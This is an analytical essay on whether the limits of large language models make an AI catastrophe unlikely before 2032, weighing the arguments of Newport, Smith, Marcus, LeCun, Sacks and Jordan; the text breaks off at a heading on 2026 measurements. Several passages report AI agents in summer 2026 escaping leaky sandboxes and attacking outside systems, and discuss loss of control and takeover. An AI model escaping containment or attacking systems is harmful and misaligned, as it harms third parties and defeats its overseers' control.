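# Does a plateau in large language models make an AI catastrophe unlikely in the near term?

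## What does it mean to call language models a plateau or a dead end?

Large language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other AI products that people have adopted since 2022. Some researchers fear that these programs, or their descendants, could within a few years cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control of the future. A popular reply is that AI might do this someday but language models could not, because they have hit a plateau or are a dead end. These critics conclude that the danger is remote and that attention belongs on the harm AI already does through fraud, discrimination, surveillance and unsafe products.

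Concluding that the danger is remote because language models will fall short requires a further argument, and most of the disagreement worth having is about that argument. But people use "plateau" and "dead end" for at least three different claims, which need to be distinguished first.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and an algorithm, rather than a person, sets them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that the network makes mistakes as it works through examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. The units sit in layers, and later layers build on what earlier ones pick out. In an image network, the early layers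 might respond to edges and the later ones to faces. "Deep learning" means training networks with many such layers. Most leading models today use one design, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network focus on the parts of its input that matter most.

Developers first train a network on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Predicting well in the middle of a chemistry textbook requires learning a good deal of chemistry, so the resulting model already holds a lot of knowledge. But it is awkward to use, because it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare its answers and training shifts the weights towards the ones they prefer. Developers then train it on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics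 problems with known answers or programs that have to pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. Models that have had a lot of this training write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and are called reasoning models. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, so that it can carry out a job with many steps.

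"Language model" covers all of these here, including the reasoning models and the agents. The main critics in 2026 mean all of them when they say that language models will fall short, and a claim about text prediction alone would be too easy to refute. Some would object that a system trained with so much trial and error is hardly a *language* model any more, which is a fair point about the name.

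Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters with broadly the same method. For years most of the gains came from scaling up initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since the start of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, they have come increasingly from later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, although bigger initial training runs still help. The returns from one kind of scaling can therefore shrink while models keep improving, and people who say "scaling is over" often mean only one kind.

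### General intelligence and what lies beyond it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including learning unfamiliar tasks. Definitions differ, which matters for any claim that language models will never reach AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with the kinds of test psychologists give people, sorted by a theory of human abilities based on about a century of statistical work on test results. The paper tested models up to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found them narrower than educated people overall but far better at some specific tasks.

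*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human yardstick altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It also faults a definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because "any cognitive task that humans can do" leaves out physical tasks like walking. It prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The choice of measure matters because a model can have a vast number of skills and still be slow to learn a new one. People judging the same model will then think general intelligence is close if they count its skills, but far off if they measure how fast it learns.

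Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers prefer the term "transformative AI", which means AI that would radically change the world, whether or not it is general. The catastrophe they worry about usually comes about through loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition doesn't require general intelligence, so proving that language models can never be general would not be enough to rule out danger from them.

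### Three claims that people run together

In April 2023 Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, called himself an "LLM plateau-ist" ("LLM" is short for large language model). He meant that he expected language models to plateau before they became transformative (Byrnes, 2023, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*). In June 2026 he added a note at the top of the post saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau", which he put down to sloppy thinking.

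He compared language models to chess engines. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16, from 2023. Chess engines show no sign of a plateau, but they are still not going to take over the world. According to the note, he should have said that language models might or might not keep getting better at some things, but will always be bad at certain others, and that they will never be transformative without those others. He thought the word "plateau" could still be accurate in one sense, because a chess engine will plateau at 50% on an exam that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. Whether a system has plateaued therefore depends on what the exam covers, so two people with different exams in mind can disagree and both be right.

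With that correction in hand, the claims come apart.

*Progress has stopped.* In this sense of a plateau, language models no longer improve, or improve much more slowly, on the measures that matter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus coined the slogan "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, as *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* acknowledges. ChatGPT came out about eight months later. Hoffmann's later interview with him in *Not on the Best Path* describes language models as having reached a "point of diminishing returns". This is a weaker claim, because returns can diminish for a long time while total progress continues, as long as someone keeps paying. The claim that progress has stopped is the easiest of the three to check, and the evidence from 2026 is heavily against it.

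*Progress continues but can never reach general intelligence.* In this sense, language models are a dead end however impressive they become. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, imagines someone trying to reach the moon who finds a way to go far higher than any tower but still cannot get there, because that takes a rocket. The history of AI makes the analogy tempting. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and the expert systems that researchers later built from explicit rules did not deliver one either. Carlini used to believe that deep neural networks would go the same way. The analogy troubles him because one can point to physical laws in the case of the moon, but nobody has a comparable law for neural networks.

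A person can believe that language models are a dead end without predicting any slowdown. *A Bear Case*, an essay written shortly after GPT-4.5 appeared in 2025, forecasts that progress will continue but that no known avenue of improvement will be enough to reach AGI. Rising scores cannot refute this view unless they come on the things that language models supposedly cannot do, so it is hard to test unless its proponents say in advance what those things are. Byrnes mostly declines to, because he thinks that publishing his reasons, if they are right, would help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. That is a respectable motive, but it leaves outsiders with little to test. He has shared one part of his case, which is that reinforcement learning (learning from reward) is much more central in the human brain than in a language model, and he believes that dangerous capabilities need it. In 2023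 he could describe it as an optional finishing step for language models. He has not changed his mind, although developers have since added much more of it.

*Progress continues but too slowly to arrive first.* Byrnes offers this version in a footnote for readers who find "plateau" too strong. In this version, language models keep improving, but so much more slowly than before that another method reaches transformative AI first. This gives no reassurance, because it implies that transformative AI will arrive sooner than language models would have produced it.

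The grounds for these claims also differ. Byrnes distinguishes theoretical plateau-ists, who think language models are not built to do what is needed, from empirical ones, who expect the world to run out of data or computing power first. Bengio and colleagues list a slowdown from bottlenecks in data or energy among the plausible courses to 2030, and an energy bottleneck could end once someone built more power stations. If the theoretical plateau-ists are right, more power stations will not help, and the field needs a different method.

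### How new is a "new paradigm"?

That different method is usually called a new paradigm. The term comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, and *Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI* describes it as the class of theories, tools and assumptions that govern progress in a scientific discipline. People in AI use it far more loosely, for anything from adding a stage of training to abandoning everything since 2010. In this report, a successor paradigm is a different basic method of building AI that could reach general intelligence where language models could not, though this definition still covers a wide range of methods.

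The first reader to comment on Byrnes's post split the claim "language models will never be AGI" into separate positions. One is that making today's exact setup bigger will never produce AGI. Another is that a transformer trained to predict text will never get there, though the same transformer might with other kinds of data or another training goal. A third is that the transformer itself is the obstacle, and a language model with a different design could succeed. Someone who holds only the first position thinks the current setup needs a modification, and the large companies try out modifications all the time.

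Byrnes uses his own categories, lettered A to F, which widen out from the language models of 2023. A and B are language models, and the slogan "scale is all you need" best fits A, the plain kind. C is a broader family around them that he says covers many possibilities that have never occurred to him. Designs in D are still deep neural networks but may have little else in common with a chatbot. E includes networks that are not "deep" in the engineers' sense, and he puts the human brain there. He gives F negligible weight. He defines a plateau-ist as someone who rules out A and B, and usually C too. He thinks E is the most likely, and as far as he knows, he is the only full-time researcher on extinction risk from AI who does.

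In 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, was calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, Byrnes judged that a pause in training ever larger models would probably be good if transformative AI falls within A or B, and maybe good if it falls within C. If it lies beyond C, he thought a pause would probably backfire, because the obstacle would then be a missing idea, and researchers kept from building bigger models might spend their time looking for it.

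In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) also asks how much of a new paradigm we need, and he adds dates. He arranges the main discoveries behind current models as an evolutionary tree. All chatbots share a recent common ancestor, and the ancestor they share with other kinds of neural network is much older. The question is then where the branch leading to general intelligence splits from the branch leading to language models.

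| Date | Advance on Alexander's tree | What it brought in |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Simple connected units |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Units stacked in layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many layers, large datasets, a lot of computing power |
| 2017 | Transformer, language models | The attention mechanism; text prediction on a large scale |
| 2022 | RLHF, chatbots | Training on human feedback |
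| 2024 | Chain of thought, test-time compute | Intermediate steps and longer computation before an answer |

Alexander expects general intelligence to branch off fairly late. He argues that it will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on computer hardware. Byrnes would agree that the brain is a neural network but dispute that this makes deep learning likely.

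Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, would go back to somewhere between 2010 and 2017. On Alexander's reading, LeCun thinks the first general intelligence may well come from deep learning, but from a branch that split off before language models. Marcus would go back further. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answered "Probably so", and Alexander describes him as combining insights from deep learning with something else. Such a hybrid is hard to show on a tree because it has two parents. One of Marcus's would also be missing from the table, since he has long wanted to bring back explicit symbols and rules of the kind researchers used before neural networks took over.

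Two of the best-known critics of language models disagree about how much of the existing technology is worth keeping, but neither would start from nothing. The dates also give a rough sense of how often such advances come, and Alexander uses them to argue that even a large advance could arrive within a few years. However, distance on the tree is an imperfect guide to difficulty. A method from an old branch might run well on the chips companies bought for language models, while a close relative of the transformer might need an idea that takes twenty years to find.

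If the critics are right that language models will never reach general intelligence, dangerous AI would have to wait until someone finds a successor paradigm and shows that it works (the discovery time), and then until someone scales it up to dangerous capability (the scale-up time). The reprieve is how much later dangerous AI arrives as a result. For example, if language models would otherwise have become dangerous in four years, and a successor takes three years to find and two to scale up, the reprieve is one year. If discovery alone takes forty years, the critics are right to be calm about the near term. Here the near term means the next five years, to the end of 2031, and the question is how much safer those years would be if language models fall short.

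## Who argues that the limits of language models remove the near-term danger?

Most of the recent statements of this view are responses to a single event. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which means giving it aims that people could accept. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as a blunder, or as fear marketing just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Axios also pointed out that such estimates were not new. Geoffrey Hinton, who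 won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

Coxon then gave a television interview to Anderson Cooper. One viewer took him to be saying that humanity might not be here in five years, while TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summarised him as telling people not to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet". Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, so a critic who shows that nothing terrible can happen by 2030 has answered Coxon but hardly addressed Hubinger. The alarm also came after a summer in which AI agents had got out of their test environments and attacked outside systems, and several of the critics had an explanation for those incidents too.

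### Critics who lean on what language models cannot do

The day after the Anthropic posts, the computer scientist Cal Newport published something close to the pure argument in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He denies that the companies can build the system their employees had in mind, a superintelligence too capable for anyone to control. He writes that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether it is possible. If it is, he says, the field is "many, many key technical innovations" short of it, and scaling language models "won't be nearly enough". He expects the companies, as they now operate, to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

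Newport anticipates the standard reply, that the models will find the missing innovations themselves by programming better versions of themselves, which then program still better ones. He dismisses this idea, recursive self-improvement, as a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. But an idea's age is weak evidence against it. In the same essay, Newport describes agents that run on language models as a fairly common technology that millions of software developers use every day with few problems. The futurists of the 1960s had no software that could do useful programming. Having it now doesn't prove that recursive self-improvement will happen, or happen fast, but it is a reason to look again at the technical details, which Newport accuses the companies of avoiding.

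He also doesn't estimate how many innovations are missing or how quickly they might come. "Many, many" innovations could take fifty years, or less if they turn out to be small or if people find several at once.

Newport also points out in the essay that AI is not the same thing as language models. The systems that beat people at games, drive cars through cities and led to a Nobel Prize for the study of proteins have very little to do with language models. He says this to show that reining in OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI in general, which seems right. But if so much good work goes on outside language models, some of the missing innovations could come from there, whatever happens to chatbots, and that makes it harder to judge how long they will take.

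Newport doesn't tell anyone to relax, either. He blames the summer's incidents on people who care less about damage along the way because they think humanity's fate depends on winning a race. He calls for outside intervention because he no longer expects the companies to reform themselves. One reader who commented under the essay thought even this was too mild. The reader pointed out that agents act very fast and that anyone can now run them in large swarms, so small defects in banking or communications systems could cause extreme harm before people had time to fix them, even without superintelligence. Newport's argument against catastrophe addresses only superintelligence. For dangers short of that, he relies on his judgment that the summer's attack was representative of what is coming.

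The economist Noah Smith makes a two-part argument in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), a post on his blog Noahpinion from when ChatGPT was new. He first argues that language models are not general intelligence, and that people mistake them for it because of a habit that works well on humans. We assume that someone who speaks cleverly and knows a lot has the rest of human intelligence too, but Smith thought a language model had only the ability to talk.

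In the second part, Smith sets aside the question of general intelligence and asks how a language model could end humanity anyway. He lists ways the species could die fairly quickly, including nuclear war, engineered disease, killer robots and mass suicide, and asks what a language model would add to each. He argues that nobody would let a chatbot's output launch missiles, and that robots don't act by reading paragraphs. A terrorist could get instructions for a weapon, but only ones the model had picked up from documents, which a determined search of the literature would also have found. Smith admits that a model might persuade people to destroy themselves, but he replies that cults and despots already do that, and that if our safeguards can't withstand a persuasive liar, we have a problem with or without AI. He adds that destroying humanity would have to be among the first bad things a rogue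 model tried, because any lesser harm would put everyone on guard.

Smith goes through the mechanisms one at a time, which is a good method and more than most writers on either side do. But nearly all his answers depend on what language models were like in 2023, when they took in and produced text and did nothing until somebody typed. He quotes a scenario in which AI systems break into a bank and hire a laboratory, and replies that language models can't deal with a banking system unless people build and train them to. People have since done that with agents. His comparison with a search engine is also out of date, because he assumed that a model can only return what somebody has already written, and in October 2026 OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from an internal model. His points about people have held up better. A nuclear command system that one clever liar could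 subvert is a bad system whether the liar is a person or an AI, and the summer of 2026 did produce the kind of smaller outrage that puts people on guard.

Smith has since changed his mind. Even in 2023 he allowed that general intelligence might exist one day and "might indeed kill us all". The first commenter called the post an attack on a straw man, since almost nobody working on AI safety thought that the chatbots of the day would destroy the world. People in the field worried about language models as a milestone, and as a reason for companies to race. The same objection applies to anyone who argues from the weaknesses of a current product, because the fear was always about later systems.

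### Human resilience, engineering and competition

Gary Marcus is a poor example of someone who makes this argument, although he looks like an obvious one. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, first defends Coxon against personal attacks and credits him with an honest account of what people at the two companies think. He then tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over the world and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would kill every human. He says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction explain it with any sophistication. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be any time soon, and he describes the premise that they are superintelligent as "not true yet, though presumably true eventually".

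Marcus mentions the limits of AI only in one parenthesis in that stack. He bases his conclusion on the claim that humanity is very hard to kill off completely, and he accuses the people he calls Doomers of underestimating humanity and knowing nothing about how war works. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt he has seen at an extinction story, but he finds that part of the book weak and unconvincing.

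Marcus had made the point about resilience before. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he recalls telling a podcast host that AI might kill some people but hardly all, because people are genetically diverse, live all over the planet and are "remarkably resourceful". ("p(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity.) He had become more worried by the time he wrote the piece, as its title indicates, but his reply to Cooper shows that he still thinks extinction by 2030 is not worth worrying much about.

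It is fair to ask how AI would cause a catastrophe. People who can't say usually answer that nobody can predict the moves of something much cleverer than themselves. Smith himself gives the example of his pet rabbits, which are in that position when he takes them to the vet. But the same answer could defend any prediction of doom. The resilience argument, however, covers less than it first seems to. Genetic variety and remote islands make it unlikely that a plague or a war would kill everyone, but they do much less to prevent the deaths of two billion people, and nothing to stop machines from taking permanent control of a humanity that is still alive. On the podcast, Marcus himself called extinction "vanishingly unlikely", but catastrophe seemed likely to him. He may have meant something smaller by "catastrophe" than the death of a large share of humanity, but it is still odd to cite him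 in support of the view that no catastrophe is near.

In March 2023, Marcus was even further from the argument that people now attribute to critics like him. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he repeated his view that language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to general intelligence, a phrase he shared with Yann LeCun, but denied that this made them safe. He worried about mediocre AI, by which he meant unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to everything. "The critical variable is not intelligence but power", he wrote, and he argued that power often comes down to access, so even an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He warned that terrorists might use language models, and the propaganda they can produce, to start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19, and that "many, many people could die". He declined to put a probability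 on any of this but insisted that it wasn't zero.

In that essay he also rejected the choice between present and future dangers. "It's not an either/or situation", he wrote, and criticising people for worrying about the wrong risks helped nobody. By September 2026 he was making some of that criticism himself. The subtitle of his reply to Cooper complains that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. He thinks that a decade of warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because whenever somebody warns that AI will kill us all, investors "toss in billions more". This argument doesn't depend on what language models can do. It may be right, but investors also had products and revenue to look at, and the reply doesn't show how much of the money followed the warnings.

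Marcus has been more consistent on policy. According to TerraDaily, he argued at a US Senate hearing in May 2023 for a national or international agency to govern AI. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that he told Fox Business viewers that AI would lead to deaths and that it wasn't enough for the companies to police themselves.

Marcus sounds less certain about timing than his headline does. In *Two dire warnings*, his first reaction to Coxon, he wrote that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do "anytime soon" and neglected current harms, but that the account was plausible and disconcerting. A month later OpenAI published its mathematical results, and Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote that the system behind them could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or a clever trick that works only on problems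 a computer can check. He could not tell which from what OpenAI had disclosed. If nobody outside the company can tell, the forecast for 2030 must be just as uncertain.

LeCun sounds far more certain. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Her title applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but the body of the article applies it to the summer's incidents with agents, which LeCun calls "totally preventable". He says the agents did what people had asked and got out because their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI companies lack a basic understanding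 of cybersecurity.

Eleven days later he spoke at an event in Seoul, which 박 (2026) covered for the Korean news site iNews24 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed proposals to slow AI down. Some of his remarks were about the limits of today's systems, which he said are not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduce knowledge that people have already gathered. His other remarks would apply to AI of any kind. He said that developers can fine-tune a language model, meaning train it a little further, so that it does not give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also argued that because AI advances gradually, in many fields at once, no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule over people.

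The remark about intelligence describes the present, so it gives little support to a forecast. LeCun's confidence about the future has to rest on his engineering argument, which his own criticism of AI companies weakens. His comparison with jets depends on proper standards. Jets are safe because regulators can ground them and because investigators have spent decades finding out why they crash. But LeCun's complaint about the summer is that leading companies built bad sandboxes and don't understand security. If he is right, the standards he is counting on are missing at the companies where they matter most, and it is little comfort that an accident could be prevented if nobody is going to prevent it.

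The summer's incidents, as LeCun describes them, look like a small example of very capable systems pursuing a badly chosen instruction by means that nobody thought to forbid. The fact that the agents were only following instructions should calm people who fear malicious machines, but it is little comfort to people who fear this kind of failure.

He also has a stake in the technology meant to succeed language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) covered a talk in which he explained why he considers language models a dead end and why he left Meta to found AMI Labs. The company builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict what will happen next. In Seoul he said that robots would need a completely new kind of AI that lets them do things nobody trained them to do. His stake doesn't make him wrong about language models, but a flaw in language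 models is not evidence about the safety of world models, which are supposed not to have that flaw. If AMI succeeds, the engineering argument will be the only one of his that still applies.

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited the state of the AI market when he declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprinted the post in full. Sacks was rejecting the prediction of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its rivals far behind and becomes godlike. He saw that the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He drew on the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of people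 and AI, with no single dominant system. Sacks considered a merger of corporate and state power the most likely dystopia, and strong competition makes such a merger harder.

Very little of Sacks's argument rests on a plateau. He made a point of praising the progress, and only in passing called general intelligence overhyped and noted that models still couldn't set their own goals. His evidence is that no company has pulled far ahead of the others. This counts against a take-off that had already begun in the summer of 2025, but it is weaker evidence against a later one, since companies would presumably stay close and keep overtaking each other until one broke away. Sacks partly concedes this when he writes that the race is dynamic and "this could change". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* added a similar caution, noting that Google took over internet search after that business had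 seemed settled.

A tie among the leading companies also doesn't show how dangerous they are, since all of them could be approaching something that none can control. Close competition gives each a reason to skip precautions. Newport, who wants the same companies restrained, blames the summer's incidents on the kind of race that Sacks was celebrating.

### Jordan's objection to superintelligence itself

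Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, is similarly calm, but for different reasons. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) contains an interview with him that appeared in the French newspaper *Libération* on 4 October. Asked whether superintelligence is an absurd idea, he answered that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term. He thinks society needs to talk about far-fetched things now and then, and he objects only when such talk dominates public discussion, because it then harms technology, young people and whole countries. He objected to the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 2019, and he regards "AGI" and "superintelligence" as later and more extreme examples of the same hype.

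According to Jordan, Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain functions and can therefore reproduce it in silicon, that we could copy the result as often as we liked, and that pooling what the copies learn would lead to exponential growth and then superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He also dismisses the summer's incidents, which he blames on bad engineering. He says chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

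Jordan differs from Newport and LeCun in how he would respond to a successor to language models. If somebody announced a method tomorrow that fixed every known weakness of language models, a critic who relied on those weaknesses would have to reconsider. Jordan would not, or not for that reason, because he doubts that intelligence is a quantity a machine could accumulate until it overpowered us. His view doesn't depend on how long a new method takes to discover, so he doesn't need to forecast the next architecture, but he does have much more to prove. In the interview he mostly describes his opponents, as naive twenty-five-year-olds or businessmen with something to sell, and he rejects the one argument he addresses, Hinton's, without going into detail. One step in Hinton's argument looks stronger than Jordan allows. A company can already run as many copies of a trained model as its chips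 can support, which is a real difference between software and people whatever one thinks of the brain.

Newport says both that superintelligence may be impossible and that it is many innovations away. Unlike Jordan, Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, so his argument offers only temporary reassurance about such machines.

### The shared argument

When people cite these critics as grounds for calm about the next few years, they usually have an argument like this in mind:

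1. Only general intelligence could cause a catastrophe.
2. Language models will not become general intelligence.
3. Nothing else will become general intelligence soon.
4. So the risk of a catastrophe in the near term is very low.
5. So attention should go to the harm that AI is doing already.

None of the critics has endorsed every step of this argument. Newport comes closest, but he wants the leading companies restrained, in part because of what their pursuit of superintelligence might lead them to do next. Marcus contradicted the opening premise in 2023, when he wrote that access matters more than intelligence. Smith contradicted it too, because he thought that an autonomous AI with many functions might be able to end humanity "even without being AGI". He also said that in the case of AI he wasn't worried about doomsayers diverting attention from real threats, which removes most of the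 motive for the last step. The argument is therefore a composite, and refuting it would not refute any of these people. It still deserves attention because headlines and everyday conversation reduce their separate reasons to it.

The first four lines form a valid argument, provided that "soon" covers the whole period up to the end of 2031. But concluding that the risk is "very low" requires high confidence in all three premises together. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, can be only about 51% sure that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If any premise is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to rule out a catastrophe, though a catastrophe would not necessarily follow. The step from low risk to a change of priorities needs a further premise, that preparing for a later danger can wait until it is closer.

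The critics write mostly about language models and say very little about the claim that no other kind of AI will become dangerous soon. Newport says only that "many, many" innovations are still needed, and he gives no dates. Sacks and Smith hardly discuss the claim, and LeCun runs a company that is trying to build a successor to language models.

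## Have language models in fact stalled?

The critics' technical arguments concern things that language models supposedly cannot do at any size, so they are arguments that the models are a dead end. In 2025, after a disappointing product launch, many people also took these arguments as proof that the models had reached a plateau. The evidence from 2026 has very different implications for the two claims.

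### What language models supposedly lack

LeCun argues that a model that learns from text gets a limited picture of the physical world, because writers don't bother to record what every reader already knows, such as how a full cup behaves when you tilt it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, makes much the same point in a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). It adds that watching video would not be enough either, because a passive observer learns which events go together, while an agent that acts can test which events cause which.

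The other half of LeCun's argument concerns planning. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 lecture in which he defined a world model as a system that predicts how an action it is considering would change the present state of the world. To plan, the system can feed each predicted state back into the model with a further action, compare where different sequences of actions end up, and start on the best one. LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this is a very bad way to choose an action.

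This argument is more persuasive for robots than for office work. A programming agent works with files and error messages, which are nearly all text, and it can write down what it expects a change to do before making it. Many language models also take in images and sound now. LeCun can reply that such predictions are shallow. He may be right, but that is a claim about degree, and it could turn out to be false of a better model. The AAAI report is also less categorical than he is, since it treats having a body as one sufficient way to learn about cause and effect, but not a strictly necessary one.

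Marcus argues that a neural network does well on cases that resemble its training examples but can fail, often unpredictably, on cases that don't. Engineers call the change from one kind of case to the other distribution shift. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus calls it the core weakness of neural networks and says he has been writing about it for nearly 30 years. That is why he wants symbolic rules as well. The rule for long addition works on numbers of any length, whereas a network that has only seen short sums may go wrong on long ones. The AAAI report draws a related contrast. Formal reasoning guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true, but the reasoning of language models is only "plausible". Just over half of those who took the AAAI survey answered its questions on reasoning, and 61.8% of them thought that reaching human-level reasoning would take at least 50% symbolic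 methods. It is hard to say what 50% means here, but the answer does show that others share Marcus's view that symbolic methods are needed.

However, a language model can use a calculator for a long sum, or write a short program and run it. Marcus could fairly call that a hybrid and claim some credit for the idea. But if such a simple hybrid is enough, the obstacle is minor and developers have already overcome it. His argument supports the claim of a dead end only if models remain unreliable with such tools.

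Language models also generally lack continual learning, which means learning on the job through lasting changes to the model. A company normally trains a model, fixes its weights and releases it. The model can read its instructions, its notes and the conversation so far, but its work doesn't change the weights, so it starts each new job from the same place. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists this among the shortcomings the AAAI panel identified, along with weak long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for particular events. Since general intelligence includes learning unfamiliar tasks, this looks like a serious gap. Developers work around it by letting agents keep notes and by releasing retrained models. Notes are good at preserving facts, such as a client's name, but probably much worse at preserving skills, such as negotiating.

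### Why 2025 looked like a plateau

The figure that people cite most often against language models comes from an AAAI survey, in which 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions on, and only 31% answered the one on embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

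The question's wording matters more than the survey's sample. The question was only about scaling up current approaches, which include more than language models. Someone who expected AGI from today's models plus one new training method could honestly have answered "very unlikely". The survey is decent evidence that researchers, most of them academics, doubted that scaling alone would be enough. It doesn't show how much they thought was missing, or how long it would take to find.

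Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, had made a similar case that February. He discussed a 2020 OpenAI paper which found that a model's errors in predicting text fall as a power law as its size, data and computing power grow. For computing power C, the prediction error (or "loss") L is roughly kC⁻ᵇ, where k and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage. Marcus argued that this was an observation and not a law of nature, so it might stop holding, and that predicting words was never the same as understanding them. He pointed to Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had fifteen times the computing power of its predecessor and still made elementary mistakes.

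His assessment of the new reasoning models has held up better than anything else he wrote that year. He granted that giving a model more time to compute would help for a while on some problems. But he noticed that everyone was showing off results on the same kinds of test, in mathematics and programming, and suggested that this was because developers could generate huge amounts of verified data there. He doubted that the method would work in the open-ended real world.

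OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to a poor reception. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* blamed a faulty system for routing questions between models, tight limits on use and changes to the model's personality that users disliked. It also blamed the name, because people expected a new number to mean a much bigger model, and GPT-5 was a refinement that OpenAI would once have called something like 4.5. The idea that AI was approaching its limits spread, and David Sacks was among those who found it politically reassuring. But GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing trend in the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The poor reception is therefore evidence of a problem with OpenAI's marketing, but only weak evidence of a slowdown.

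By October, Marcus had compiled the list of setbacks behind "Game over". It began with a June paper from Apple, which he read as confirming that reasoning models still could not handle distribution shift. A study from Arizona State University extended the finding. GPT-5 was next on the list, followed by the views of two researchers. Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on reinforcement learning, had thanked Marcus for his critiques and agreed with them. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, thought that capable agents were not close and AGI was a decade away. The last item was Demis Hassabis's public rebuke over an OpenAI researcher's inflated claims about mathematics.

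The experiments on that list deserve more weight than the endorsements, but they tested models from early 2025 and could not show what later models would do. The entry on mathematics became outdated fastest, because a year later the companies had results they did not need to exaggerate.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

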